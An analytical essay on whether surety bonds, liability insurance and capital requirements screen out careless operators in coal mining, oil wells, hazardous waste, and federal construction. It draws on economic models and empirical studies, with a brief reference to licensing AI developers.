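# Do bonds, insurance and capital requirements keep careless operators out of risky industries? Evidence from oil, mining, construction and trucking, and its bearing on licensing AI developers

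## What financial assurance is and what it would mean for it to screen

Financial assurance is any rule that makes an operator show, before or while it operates, that money exists to meet its future obligations or pay for harm it may cause. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd 2001) lists US rules of this kind for landfills, oil tankers, hazardous waste plants, underground fuel tanks, nuclear power stations, wells and mines. Builders on public works also need bonds, which Congress has required on federal projects since 1894. *The Importance of Surety Bonds in Construction*, by the Surety & Fidelity Association of America, traces the idea to a Mesopotamian clay tablet of about 2750 BC, which records a merchant's guarantee that one farmer would tend another's fields.

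Governments adopt these rules mainly because firms disappear. A coal operator earns its money now but must restore the land, a process called reclamation, perhaps thirty years later, when it may be bankrupt or dissolved. Boyd put the number of orphan wells (unplugged oil and gas wells with no solvent owner) at about 57,000, after states had already plugged some 13,000. A deposit that the firm cannot take with it eases that problem whether the firm was careful or not. Supporters often also hope that the need to find a deposit or a willing insurer will keep careless operators from opening at all. Some proposals would make AI developers carry insurance or post other security, so the same hope now applies to them. Whether these rules keep careless operators out is a separate question from whether the money will be there, and it needs separate evidence.

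### The forms it takes

The forms of assurance differ in who holds the money, who loses it if the operator defaults, and whether anybody examines the operator beforehand.

| Form | Who holds the money | Who bears the loss on default | Who examines the operator first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The regulator, or a bank account on which only the regulator can draw | The operator | Nobody |
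| Letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) | The bank | The bank, if it cannot recover from the operator | The bank, as a lender |
| Surety bond (a surety company's promise to pay or perform) | The surety | The surety, if it cannot recover from the operator | The surety |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer up to the policy limit, victims beyond it | The insurer, in varying depth |
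| Minimum capital (a floor on net worth) | The operator | Victims and the public, once the capital has gone | The regulator, from the accounts |
| Self-bond (the operator's own promise) | The operator | The public | The regulator, from the accounts |
| Blanket bond (one fixed sum for all sites) | Whoever backs the bond | The backer up to the fixed sum, the public beyond it | Whoever backs the bond |
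| Industry pool | A common fund | The other members, then the public | The state, in some pools |

Cash is the simplest form of financial assurance. Before a US coal mine opens, the operator must file a bond large enough for the regulator to restore the land itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983), the operator can use a cash account, government bonds, certificates of deposit or a first mortgage on land. Tawil (2003), in *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, explained that a cash deposit costs the operator the gap between the interest rate at which it borrows the cash and the rate the deposit earns. Owners of hazardous waste sites may build up a trust fund by instalments, an option described in the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide, *Financial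 Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*, but an owner who fails halfway through the schedule leaves the fund half empty.

With a letter of credit, a bank irrevocably promises to pay the regulator on demand once the regulator gives notice that the operator has forfeited. No money moves before then. A surety bond works in much the same way for the regulator, except that the surety may sometimes do the restoration instead of paying for it. Surety bonds are the usual choice. They made up $7.8 billion of the $10.2 billion that regulators held for coal mines in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Surety bonds are also cheap, at 0.37 to 3.5 percent of face value a year in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Tawil.

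Liability insurance usually covers costs that may never arise. A mine will certainly need restoring, but it may never injure anyone. If it does, the operator's insurer pays the victims. The legal minimums are modest. A coal operator needs $300,000 of cover per accident. A hazardous waste site needs $1 million for a fire or explosion, and another $3 million for a slow leak if it stores waste in or on land.

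A minimum capital requirement involves no outsider. The closest equivalent in these programmes is EPA's financial test, which lets a hazardous waste owner go without a bond if its tangible net worth (assets minus debts, excluding intangibles such as goodwill) exceeds $10 million and it meets several other ratios. Under one version of the test, its net worth must also be at least six times the expected clean-up cost. The money stays in the business, where the owner can lose it and other creditors can claim it.

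A self-bond adds little to that arrangement beyond a signed promise. GAO's *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2016) found that, among the mining and energy activities it compared, federal rules allowed self-bonds only for coal mining. To qualify, an operator needs five years in business and either an A credit rating or moderate debt combined with enough net worth or equipment. Its self-bonds may not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the country. These criteria all concern solvency or longevity, so an operator with a long list of environmental violations could meet them. A parent company's guarantee works the same way, but relies on the parent's accounts instead of the operator's.

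Until 2024 an oil company could cover all its wells on federal land in one state with a single $25,000 blanket bond. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense pointed out in *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026) that a company with 10 wells posted the same sum as a company with 100. That works out at $2,500 a well for the first company and $250 a well for the second. The statewide minimum is now $500,000, but in June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management, which leases the land, proposed going back to $25,000.

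In an industry pool, operators cover one another's defaults. In the coal pools that GAO described in 2018, each operator posts a bond at a rate per acre that may fall short of the full cost of restoring the site, and pays a fee on every ton it mines. The state uses the combined fund to restore sites that members abandon. Some states vary the rate per acre with the operator's compliance record, so a pool is one of the few arrangements here whose price can depend directly on conduct. Tawil warned that pools can generally absorb some members' defaults but not everyone's. That is a problem in coal mining, where one fall in the coal price can bankrupt many firms at once.

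### Why a surety bond is closer to credit than to insurance

The US Supreme Court distinguished surety bonds from insurance in *Pearlman v. Reliance Insurance Co.* (1962), writing that the usual view in commerce was "that suretyship is not insurance." The law firm Wright, Constable & Skeen cites the case in *The Distinction Between Suretyship and Insurance*. People tend to class surety bonds as insurance because most of the companies that issue them belong to insurance groups.

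A surety bond has three parties: the operator, the government that benefits from the bond, and the surety. If the surety pays the government, the operator must reimburse the surety, whereas an insurance policy has only two parties and the customer does not repay the insurer for a claim. Schubert (2002), in *Availability of Bonds to Meet Federal Requirements for Mining, Oil and Gas*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the surety industry, compared the arrangement to a bank's line of credit and said that surety bonds are, in theory, written to a loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) of zero. According to *About Surety Bonding*, from NASBP, the trade association of the brokers who sell these bonds, a surety almost always requires the people who own or control the company, and their spouses, to sign the repayment agreement too.

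An insurer expects claims and sets its premiums to cover them, so it can take on a risky customer at a higher price. A surety behaves more like a cautious lender and tends to turn risky customers away. GAO's *Surface Mining* (1988) found that sureties for coal bonds in four states refused business when a loss looked likelier, rather than raising their rates. Rates had stayed at 5 to 6 percent of the bond's value over a five-year term, while a quarter of the companies writing such bonds since 1984 had left the market. Some of those that remained wanted collateral worth as much as the bond. When the surety market tightened in 2001 and 2002, however, prices also rose, by 20 to 500 percent in an analysis that Tawil cites.

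A surety can keep a firm out of an industry by refusing to bond it, because a firm that cannot get a bond at any price may have to close, while one that pays a higher premium stays in business. Whether sureties use that power against careless firms depends on what they look for. Schubert said they consider how likely the operator is to do the work and how likely it is to repay the surety if it does not. Care mostly affects whether the work gets done, while repayment depends on wealth. A surety can therefore accept a rich operator that might botch the job, because the operator could easily cover the surety's loss.

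Sureties do not always examine applicants closely. Their loss ratio ran between 20 and 26 percent in the late 1990s and reached 82.5 percent in 2001. Schubert and Tawil both attribute the losses partly to sureties relaxing their standards in the 1990s as they competed for customers. A slowing economy and some large bankruptcies explain much of the rest. How closely sureties examine applicants therefore depends partly on the insurance market, which the regulator does not control.

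### Paying, behaving and leaving

A bonding rule can pay for damage, change how operators behave (the conduct effect), and change which firms operate. Advocates often credit it with all three based on evidence for one.

Federal coal rules set two separate requirements for a state that wants to replace ordinary bonds with its own scheme. The scheme must secure enough money to restore any site in default, and it must give operators "a substantial economic incentive" to comply. Neither requirement addresses who may mine. GAO noted in 2018 that the regulations do not define what counts as a substantial incentive.

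Payment is the easiest effect to measure. Between July 2007 and June 2016, regulators collected on more than 450 coal assurances. GAO found that the money was enough to restore the site in 52 percent of cases and too little in 22 percent, with the rest undecided. A careless operator with a large enough bond counts as a success in these figures, because taxpayers don't have to pay for the cleanup.

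Financial assurance affects an operator's conduct through the money the operator stands to lose or get back. A coal operator can recover 60 percent of its bond once it has refilled and regraded the land, more once plants are growing, and the rest only after a waiting period of five or ten years. A cash bond therefore gives the operator a strong reason to do the work, without anyone having to examine the operator. With a surety bond, the pressure comes from the operator's agreement to repay the surety and occasionally from the surety's own oversight. In 1988, GAO found one surety company that charged more than the usual fee and inspected its clients' mines frequently. A blanket bond gives a weaker incentive, because an operator with a hundred wells under one bond gets nothing back for plugging the first. A pool with a flat fee gives a weaker incentive still, because members who meet their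 obligations pay for those who don't.

Firms leave, or never start, when they cannot get or afford the assurance. Boyd argues for assurance partly because the insurers, sureties and banks that provide it have their own money at risk, and so bring "a self-interested set of eyes" to the operator's affairs. That scrutiny could improve conduct or push firms out, and the two effects are hard to tell apart without looking closely. Boyd also pointed out that most programmes let wealthy, stable firms qualify on the strength of their own accounts, which means no outside provider scrutinises them.

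### Careless, small and thinly capitalised

Judging whether the right firms leave requires distinguishing three kinds of firm. A careless firm skips precautions that are worth more to society than they cost. A small firm has few sites or little output. A thinly capitalised firm has few assets compared with the harm it might do or the clean-up it will owe. These traits often occur together, but a firm can have any one of them without the others.

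Carelessness, small size and thin capital are different traits, and a firm can have one without the others. A careless mining company with an A credit rating and billions in assets could put off repairs to a waste dam year after year to protect its profits, and it would still pass every financial test described above. A family firm with one gravel pit could keep its slopes stable and have already deposited the full cost of restoring the pit in cash. It would be small, but neither careless nor thinly capitalized. Boyd gives a real example of thin capital, citing an EPA study of 40 medium-sized waste disposal firms. Of these, 37 had assurance obligations larger than their entire net worth, so they owed, or would owe, more than they owned. That figure doesn't show that they were careless. Some firms make themselves thinly capitalized on purpose, by paying out their profits or holding their assets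 abroad.

Assurance rules affect these groups differently. A fixed fee or deposit burdens small firms most, because they have less output to spread it over. A net-worth floor burdens thinly capitalised firms, and a $10 million floor also excludes nearly every small firm, however sound. These rules exclude careless firms more often than careful ones only if someone reviews a firm's conduct before deciding whether to let it operate, or if careless firms tend to be small or thinly capitalised.

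### How to tell whether a rule screens

Screening means removing careless firms at a higher rate than careful firms of the same size. A hypothetical industry shows why the comparison has to hold size constant.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 firms. Of the 800 small firms, 30 percent are careless, and of the 200 large firms, 10 percent are, so 260 firms, or 26 percent of the industry, are careless. The government then requires a bond that half the small firms cannot afford, and chance alone determines which half. Four hundred small firms close, and 140 of the remaining 600 firms are careless, or 23.3 percent. The careless share has fallen, but the bond did no screening, because it closed half of the careless small firms (120 of 240) and half of the careful ones (280 of 560).

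Accidents would fall too. If a careless firm has three accidents a decade and a careful firm has one, the industry's total falls 42 percent, from 1,520 a decade to 880. Nearly all of that comes from having 40 percent fewer firms. Accidents per firm fall only from 1.52 to 1.47, and if the surviving firms take over the work of those that closed, much of the drop disappears. A conduct effect would also cut accidents, even if no firm left. So the fall in accidents that supporters of a new requirement usually cite does not prove that the requirement screens out careless firms.

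Even counting exits can mislead. In the invented industry, the rule closed 46 percent of careless firms and 38 percent of careful ones, but it did not screen for conduct. No large firm closed, and small firms closed at the same rate whether they were careless or careful. The overall rates differed because careless firms were more likely to be small. A second rule that also closed 400 small firms, 200 of them careless and 200 careful, would screen. It would close 83 percent of careless small firms and 36 percent of careful small firms, leaving an industry in which 10 percent of firms are careless. Both rules would produce the same number of closures and the same complaints from small business.

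To find out whether a financial assurance rule screens out careless operators, researchers therefore need to compare firms of similar size and see whether those with worse records of violations, spills or unrestored sites left more often. The records have to predate the rule's announcement, because firms may clean up in response to it. They should count incidents per well, truck or site, or busier firms will look careless. Firms with bad records also fail more often in ordinary times, through fines and lawsuits, so the difference in exit rates has to be compared with the difference before the rule or in a place without one.

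This test still has some difficulties. A firm that sells its wells to a weaker buyer, or reopens under another name, counts as an exit although the hazard is still there. Firms that never applied because of the rule have no record to examine, so the best available evidence is the later conduct of new entrants. A net-worth floor might also pass the test even if nobody examined any firm's conduct, because thinly capitalized firms may tend to have worse records than other firms of the same size. That would be screening by proxy, and it would also exclude thinly capitalized firms that were careful.

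Most of the available evidence compares operators by size rather than by how careful they are. After seven sureties failed in the mid-1980s, GAO surveyed the coal operators who had lost their bonds. Those producing under 100,000 tons a year replaced only 10 percent of the value of their lost bonds with new surety bonds, while larger operators replaced 75 percent. GAO expected that if the shortage continued, some reliable operators would give up mining, along with some who would have defaulted anyway. Its comparison by tonnage does not show whether sureties were refusing careless small operators or small operators in general.

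## Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care, and when a requirement would correct it

Economists have reason to expect that a thinly capitalised firm will often, though not always, be careless, because it cannot lose more than it owns. If it owns $1 million and does $10 million of harm, a court can take the $1 million, and the victims or the taxpayer bear the other $9 million. Shavell (1986) gave this idea its standard form in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointing out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly as if it were $30,000. Economists call such a person or firm judgment-proof, even one that could pay part of what it owes.

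### What the firm leaves out of its sums

A firm with assets *y* spends *x* on care, which leaves a chance *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the cost to the firm as *x + p(x) min(y, h)*, where *min(y, h)* is the smaller of the firm's assets and the harm. The two costs are the same if the firm could pay for the harm in full. If it could not, it weighs the cost of care against a loss smaller than the harm, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes.

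Suppose a depot stores solvents, and a bad leak would do $10 million of damage to its neighbours. Leak detectors, and staff to watch them, cost $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a bad leak from 5 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $500,000 a year to $100,000, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs. But if the depot owns only $1 million, it can lose no more than that, and its own expected loss falls from $50,000 a year to $10,000. It would spend $200,000 to save $40,000, so it skips the precaution.

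The firm gains financially from the detectors when it has more than $5 million to lose. Above that amount, the 0.04 fall in probability multiplied by the firm's potential loss exceeds the detectors' $200,000 cost.

The $5 million threshold depends on how the firm pays for care and on the liability rule. Shavell treats care as effort, which does not reduce the firm's assets. If the depot instead buys the detectors with assets its victims could claim, the threshold falls to $4.95 million, because the victims cannot take money already spent. The liability rule matters more. The $5 million figure assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it skipped a reasonable precaution, so installing the detectors removes its whole 5 percent chance of a ruinous judgment, and they pay for themselves once it has $4 million.

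A firm's incentive to take care also depends on whether a precaution reduces the chance of an accident or the damage it does. Suppose that, for the same $200,000, the depot could build a containment wall that leaves the chance of a leak at 5 percent but cuts the damage from $10 million to $2 million. Expected harm again falls by $400,000. A depot with $2 million or less gains nothing from the wall, because a leak would bankrupt it with or without one, and the wall is worth its cost only to a firm with more than $6 million. Kim and Koh (2019) reworked Shavell's model for precautions of this type in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and found that it could be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity altogether.

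Judgment-proof firms also open when they should not. Suppose the depot earns $150,000 a year before paying for detectors or accidents, and its owners take the profit out each year, so that it never has more than $1 million at stake. It expects to pay $50,000 a year in damages, so it makes money. But the expected harm is $500,000 a year, so society loses $350,000. Installing the detectors would not make the depot worth running, because the detectors and the remaining risk together cost $300,000 a year, twice what it earns. When a business cannot cover its own expected harm even with good precautions, society gains if it closes. Some of the firms that exit after a new requirement will be of this kind, and people who complain about lost firms do not distinguish them from the rest.

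The depot also won't buy insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium on a $10 million policy would cover damage it would never have paid for itself. In Shavell's 1986 model, a firm that cares only about its average return never buys such insurance, and a cautious owner buys it only above a critical level of wealth. Governments that want these firms insured therefore have to require it.

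### A capital floor and two kinds of insurance

Suppose three depots each have $1 million in assets and could each do $10 million of harm. Two are old, and their detectors would cost $200,000 a year. Before precautions and accidents, one old depot earns $150,000 and the other $600,000. The third depot also earns $600,000, but it is modern, and its detectors cost only $30,000. That is less than the $40,000 they save the owner, so the modern depot already has them and is a careful firm despite its few assets.

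The government could require $6 million of capital or a $10 million insurance policy. The insurer might base the policy's price on the care it observes, or charge every depot the same. The table shows each depot's annual value to society, which is its earnings minus the cost of any precaution and the expected harm.

| Depot | No requirement | $6 million capital floor | Insurance priced on care | Insurance at one price |
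|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, earns $150,000 | Open, careless: −$350,000 | Closed: 0 | Closed: 0 | Closed: 0 |
| Old, earns $600,000 | Open, careless: +$100,000 | Closed: 0 | Open, careful: +$300,000 | Open, careless: +$100,000 |
| Modern, earns $600,000 | Open, careful: +$470,000 | Closed: 0 | Open, careful: +$470,000 | Open, careless: +$100,000 |
| Total | +$220,000 | 0 | +$770,000 | +$200,000 |

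The capital floor closes all three unless their owners can find another $5 million each. It rightly closes the depot that earns $150,000, but it also closes the modern depot, which was careful and worth $470,000 a year. Shavell complained in 1986 that a floor is "undiscriminating in whom it excludes". His example was a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Anyone willing to pay $100,000 ought to be able to run it, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would turn some of those people away.

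A minimum asset requirement can still be better than none. With two more depots like the one that earns $150,000, the total without a requirement would be a loss of $480,000 a year, and closing every depot would be better. In Shavell's 2005 model, some requirement is worth having exactly when the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm from doing it with no care, which is $500,000 a year for these depots. The best requirement is always lower than the harm an accident would cause, though. A firm with $9.9 million takes almost the same care as one with $10 million, so excluding it prevents almost no harm and loses whatever good business it would have done.

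A floor can make a firm more careful without closing it if the owner can raise more money. If the owner of the old depot that earns $600,000 puts in another $5 million, the depot stays open, and it installs the detectors because it now has $6 million to lose. The number of firms a floor closes therefore depends partly on how easily they can raise capital.

Insurance priced on care has the highest total, and no alternative beats it in any row. The insurer charges a premium equal to the expected harm, so the $10 million policy costs $500,000 if the depot has no detectors and $100,000 if it has them. An old depot installs detectors because spending $200,000 on them saves $400,000 in premiums. Its total bill is $300,000, which equals the cost of its business to society, and only the depot that earns $150,000 has to close. The insurance requirement also shuts out fewer poor firms than a capital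 floor, since a careful owner needs $100,000 for the premium instead of $6 million. Shavell proved that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best capital floor. He added the caveat that some individuals cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worthwhile. Firms that can borrow against future earnings do not have that problem.

Insurance of this kind can also screen in the strict sense, by driving out careless operators. Suppose two depots have the same size and assets, and each earns $250,000. The old one, which had been careless, faces costs of $300,000 and closes, while the modern one faces costs of $130,000 and stays. But much of the benefit comes from depots that stay and take more care, so a requirement that worked very well might cause few exits.

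All of this depends on the insurer being able to see whether a depot has detectors. If it cannot, it must charge every depot the same, and a depot with full cover gains nothing by spending money on care. Insurers will expect that and charge every depot $500,000. The depot that earns $150,000 closes, as it should. The old depot that earns $600,000 keeps running without detectors, and the modern depot switches its detectors off. In his 1986 paper, Shavell described an electricity company with $200 million that must insure a nuclear plant for $1 billion. Without insurance, it might pay for extra inspections and staff training to protect its $200 million. Once insured, it might drop them if they did not affect its premium.

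Laws often soften this by letting a firm count its own assets towards the required sum and insure only the rest, so that it keeps something to lose. But as Shavell noted in 2005, the premium reduces those assets. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to protect. He found that when insurers cannot see how much care a firm takes, either compulsory insurance or a minimum capital requirement can be better. Insurance is better where precautions make little difference and the main problem is too many operators, because it charges each of them for the expected harm. A capital requirement is better where the operators who can meet it are worth having and their care matters a lot, because it does not weaken their incentive to take care.

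A single price can drive careful firms out before careless ones. Some owners, out of conscience or habit, take precautions that cost them more than they save. Suppose half of the old depots keep their detectors running whatever the insurer charges. The average chance of a leak is then 3 percent and the single price is $300,000. A careful old depot pays that plus $200,000 for its detectors, or $500,000 in all, while a careless one pays only the $300,000. If both earn $400,000 before these costs, the careful one closes and the careless one stays open. As careful depots leave, the insurer has to raise its price towards $500,000, and the careless depots eventually close as well.

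These calculations also assume that the people harmed are strangers to the firm. Shavell argued that if they are its customers, such requirements tend to do more harm than good, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer. The neighbours of a solvent depot cannot influence it this way because they don't buy from it.

### Do firms arrange to have little to lose?

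The depots happen to have $1 million each, but real owners can decide how much a firm has to lose, and some have decided on very little. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and both companies were illegally discharging the chemical into the James River. Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that the EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the company, then worth $32, never paid.

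Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the US economy. They studied hazards such as carcinogens, whose victims fall ill long after exposure, when a small employer may have closed. Changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave large firms a reason to move dangerous work into companies with little to lose. If many did so, the number of small firms should have grown fastest in dangerous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins found that pattern in regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations over the period to the outsourcing of risky work.

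The entry figures do not show that evasion was the motive. Hansmann and Kraakman accepted the finding in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), but noted that Ringleb and Wiggins had not reported how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of large ones and how many were independent. The difference matters a good deal for a capital floor, because a rich parent can top up its subsidiary's capital, while an independent firm may have no such backer. Hamilton offered a different explanation in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (1998). In his model every firm can pay in full and takes the right amount of care, yet small firms can still multiply when liability rises. If the extra liability raises the cost of an additional unit of output more than it raises the average cost per unit, the plant size with the lowest average cost shrinks, and new firms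 make up the lost production.

The evidence from oil shipping conflicts. Hansmann and Kraakman reported that after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, Shell announced that it would hire independent contractors to carry its crude oil, to insulate itself from liability for spills. But Brooks's *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that contracting out in the oil industry fell after the spill had raised liability. The paper's explanation is that a contractor close to insolvency takes less care, and the extra accidents can cost the oil company more than it saves by contracting out.

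Alberini and Austin used records of chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states imposing strict liability for contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. Strict liability appeared to reduce the severity of spills only after they accounted for states with serious spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that firms were passing riskier processes to smaller companies. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier production without necessarily becoming more numerous. That weakens Ringleb and Wiggins's claim about the number of small firms, but firms sheltered from liability may still do more of the dangerous work.

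The most direct evidence on care comes from Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2018), which studied a US Supreme Court decision that made it harder to charge some parent companies for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Toxic emissions at the affected subsidiaries rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to others. The cause appeared to be lower spending on pollution control, with no sign that the plants were producing more. So firms do take less care when less of their owners' money is at stake, but the effect is modest, and most of the care these plants took evidently had other causes.

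Owners can also leave less for victims to collect by borrowing against a firm's assets, without setting up a new firm. Che and Spier report that New York taxi owners in the 1990s borrowed heavily against their medallions, the licences to operate a cab, which were worth about $275,000 each. They also split large fleets into companies with two or three cabs apiece. Victims who won in court often found nothing to collect, because the lenders were paid first. A capital requirement that ignores debts would not catch such borrowing. A depot with $6 million of tanks and a $5.5 million mortgage on them has $500,000 to lose, and will be as careful as a debt-free firm with $500,000. Che and Spier think some secured borrowing is useful, because its lower interest rate leaves the owner with more to lose and so a better reason to take care. The damage comes from borrowing against everything.

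### Five conditions for screening

A requirement will be a good screen to the extent that five conditions hold.

1. Careless firms are mostly those that could not pay. A depot worth $50 million that skips the detectors is already throwing away $400,000 a year in expected damages to save $200,000. Its problem may be poor management, or bonuses that depend on this year's profit, and making it prove that it has $10 million will not help. A capital floor relies on this condition entirely. Whether it holds is a question of fact, and the Texas reform of oil and gas bonding is a good place to look for an answer.

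2. A surety or insurer can see care and price it, or can refuse firms that lack it. The provider need not see everything. A fully insured old depot will install detectors as long as they bring its premium down by more than $200,000, half of the discount that a perfectly informed insurer would give. With a smaller discount it will not bother. A cash deposit can improve conduct without this, but it keeps out everyone who lacks the cash, careful or not.

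3. The amount is near the likely harm. If the old depot needs only $3 million of assets and cover combined, the detectors save it 4 percent of $3 million, or $120,000 a year, and it skips them even if the insurer sees everything. With a $25,000 blanket bond and nothing else at stake, they would save it $1,000. Any sum above $5 million is enough to get the detectors installed, but weeding out businesses that do more harm than good takes the full $10 million. At $6 million, an old depot with detectors faces costs of $260,000 instead of $300,000, so one that earns $280,000 stays open when it should close. Asking for more than $10 million would only keep out more firms and encourage the others to spend too much on care.

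4. The owner cannot shed the obligation. Selling the site to a weaker company, mortgaging it or closing the business can each leave the hazard in place with no money behind it. Hansmann and Kraakman note that shareholders commonly remain liable for only three to five years after a company dissolves, and solvents can sit in groundwater for longer than that. The security has to stay with the site, or the seller has to remain liable until the buyer posts its own.

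5. The security does not fail together with the firm. A depot that meets a $6 million floor with its own tanks has the right incentive only while the tanks are worth $6 million. If the storage trade slumps and their value falls to $2 million, the detectors stop paying for themselves just when the owner is looking for costs to cut. A fire that injures the neighbours may burn the tanks too, and with them the money that was to pay for the injuries. A parent company in the same trade, or a surety that has backed most of the industry, can fail in the same slump. Cash in the regulator's account does not depend on the depot's fortunes.

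## Can a surety or insurer tell careful firms from careless ones? Construction bonds and fuel tank insurance

The argument for using private providers depends mostly on the second of the five conditions, that a surety or insurer can see how careful a firm is and act on it. Construction bonds and fuel tank insurance both allow a test of this condition, because US governments changed the rules for some firms but not for similar ones. Sureties have the harder job, because care on a building site depends on how people work, while care at a petrol station depends largely on the kind of tank in the ground.

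### How a surety examines a contractor

Under the Miller Act of 1935, a contractor that wins a federal construction job above a set value must supply two bonds. The performance bond, usually for the whole contract price, covers the government if the contractor does not finish. The payment bond covers unpaid subcontractors and suppliers. The contractor picks a surety from the Treasury's list of approved companies, and the Treasury limits how large a bond each company may write.

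A surety first asks a contractor for documents. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) lists audited accounts, an organisation chart naming key staff, a business plan, a record of completed jobs and letters of recommendation. *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018) adds the contractor's profits, the ability of its managers and its backlog, meaning the work it has already taken on. A contractor with too large a backlog can run out of cash or supervisors halfway through a job. Past jobs and references help show how careful a contractor is, but much of the rest helps show whether it will stay solvent.

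The surety then refuses the contractor or quotes a premium. Most US premiums fall between 0.5 and 3 percent of the contract price and vary with the contractor and the size, type and length of the job. The contractor adds the premium to its bid, so a firm the surety considers risky has to bid higher and is less likely to win.

That penalty is small. On a $1 million job, the cheapest bond costs about $5,000 and the most expensive about $30,000. A contractor that saved $50,000 by skimping on supervision could pay the highest premium and still underbid a careful rival that paid the lowest. So if sureties keep careless firms out of public works, they must do it mainly by refusing to bond them.

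Once work starts, the surety has a legal right to information on progress and payments, and the government and the contractor need its consent before they change the contract's terms. If the contractor fails, the surety can fund the contractor to finish the work, hire a replacement or, as a last resort, pay out the value of the bond. A bank that issues a letter of credit has much less reason to monitor the contractor, because it holds the contractor's pledged assets and expects to lose nothing.

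Fewer than 1 percent of federal construction contractors default, but that rate alone cannot show whether the bonds required by the Miller Act are worth the money. Critics of the Act take the low rate as a sign that the bonds are a waste, while Giuffrida and Rovigatti reply that the bonds may be keeping the rate so low.

### Poor firms and low bids

Governments that give work to the lowest bidder have a reason to want bonds that is unrelated to how careful firms are. Calveras and colleagues described it in a model published in 2004. Firms in the model are equally efficient and differ only in their assets, *A*, which the government cannot observe. A job costs *c* on average, but with probability *q* it costs *k*<sub>B</sub> more, and otherwise *k*<sub>G</sub> less. A firm that cannot absorb the overrun goes bankrupt and leaves the government to finish the job.

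The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, so each firm does best to bid the lowest price it would accept. A firm with assets of at least *k*<sub>B</sub> bids *c*. A poorer firm bids *c* − *k*<sub>G</sub> + *qA*/(1 − *q*), so the fewer assets it has, the lower its bid.

Suppose a job will cost either $9 million or $11 million, with equal chances. A firm with $1 million or more bids $10 million, the average cost. A firm with $200,000 will take the job for $9.2 million, because it doubles its money if the cost is low and can lose only its $200,000 of the $1.8 million loss if the cost is high. An auction therefore tends to pick the firm closest to bankruptcy, and more bidders make this more likely. If one firm in ten is too poor to absorb the overrun, the chance that such a firm wins is 27 percent with three bidders and 65 percent with ten.

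A surety that can see each firm's assets charges poor firms enough to cover its expected loss. In the model, a bond of *k*<sub>B</sub>/(1 − *q*), $2 million in this example, is enough to remove the poor firm's advantage. Ignoring interest, the firm with $200,000 pays a fee of $800,000, the firm with $1 million pays nothing, and both bid $10 million. Calveras and colleagues concluded that the US practice of requiring a bond for the full contract price can be excessive. Letters of credit do worse in their model, because a firm that has pledged assets to a bank has less left to absorb an overrun.

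A fee of $800,000 would be 8 percent of the price, well above what US sureties usually charge, so a surety would probably refuse to bond a firm this weak.

The sureties in this model are good at judging firms' wealth, but they learn nothing about care, because all the firms are equally careful. Bonds still reduce the number of abandoned projects, so evidence that bonding makes public works run better does not by itself show that sureties can spot carelessness. A follow-up paper, *Surety Bonds with Fair and Unfair Pricing* (2010), finds that when sureties add a charge in proportion to the money they put at risk, contractors that are more solvent become even more likely to win. Ganuza applies similar reasoning to accidents and finds that a stricter liability standard can backfire where firms compete for contracts, by improving the chances of poorer, less efficient firms.

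### What happened when fewer contracts needed bonds

On 1 October 2010 the US government raised the threshold above which federal construction contracts needed bonds from $100,000 to $150,000, after a routine review for inflation. The same change raised the threshold for other checks on federal contracts of all kinds, including formal bidding procedures, certified costs and progress reports. A new $120,000 building contract was therefore exempt from both the bonds and the checks, while a computer services contract of the same size was newly exempt only from the checks, because the Miller Act, which requires the bonds, applies only to construction.

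| Contract value | Construction before | Construction after | Other services before | Other services after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $150,000 | Checks and bonds | Checks and bonds | Checks | Checks |
| $100,000 to $150,000 | Checks and bonds | Neither | Checks | Neither |
| Under $100,000 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Giuffrida and Rovigatti used this pattern to separate the effect of bonds from the effect of checks in federal contracts from 2005 to 2015. To estimate the effect of losing both, they measured how the middle band of construction contracts changed after October 2010 and subtracted the change in construction contracts above $150,000, which kept both. They did the same for other services, where the middle band lost only the checks. The difference between the two results is the effect of losing the bonds.

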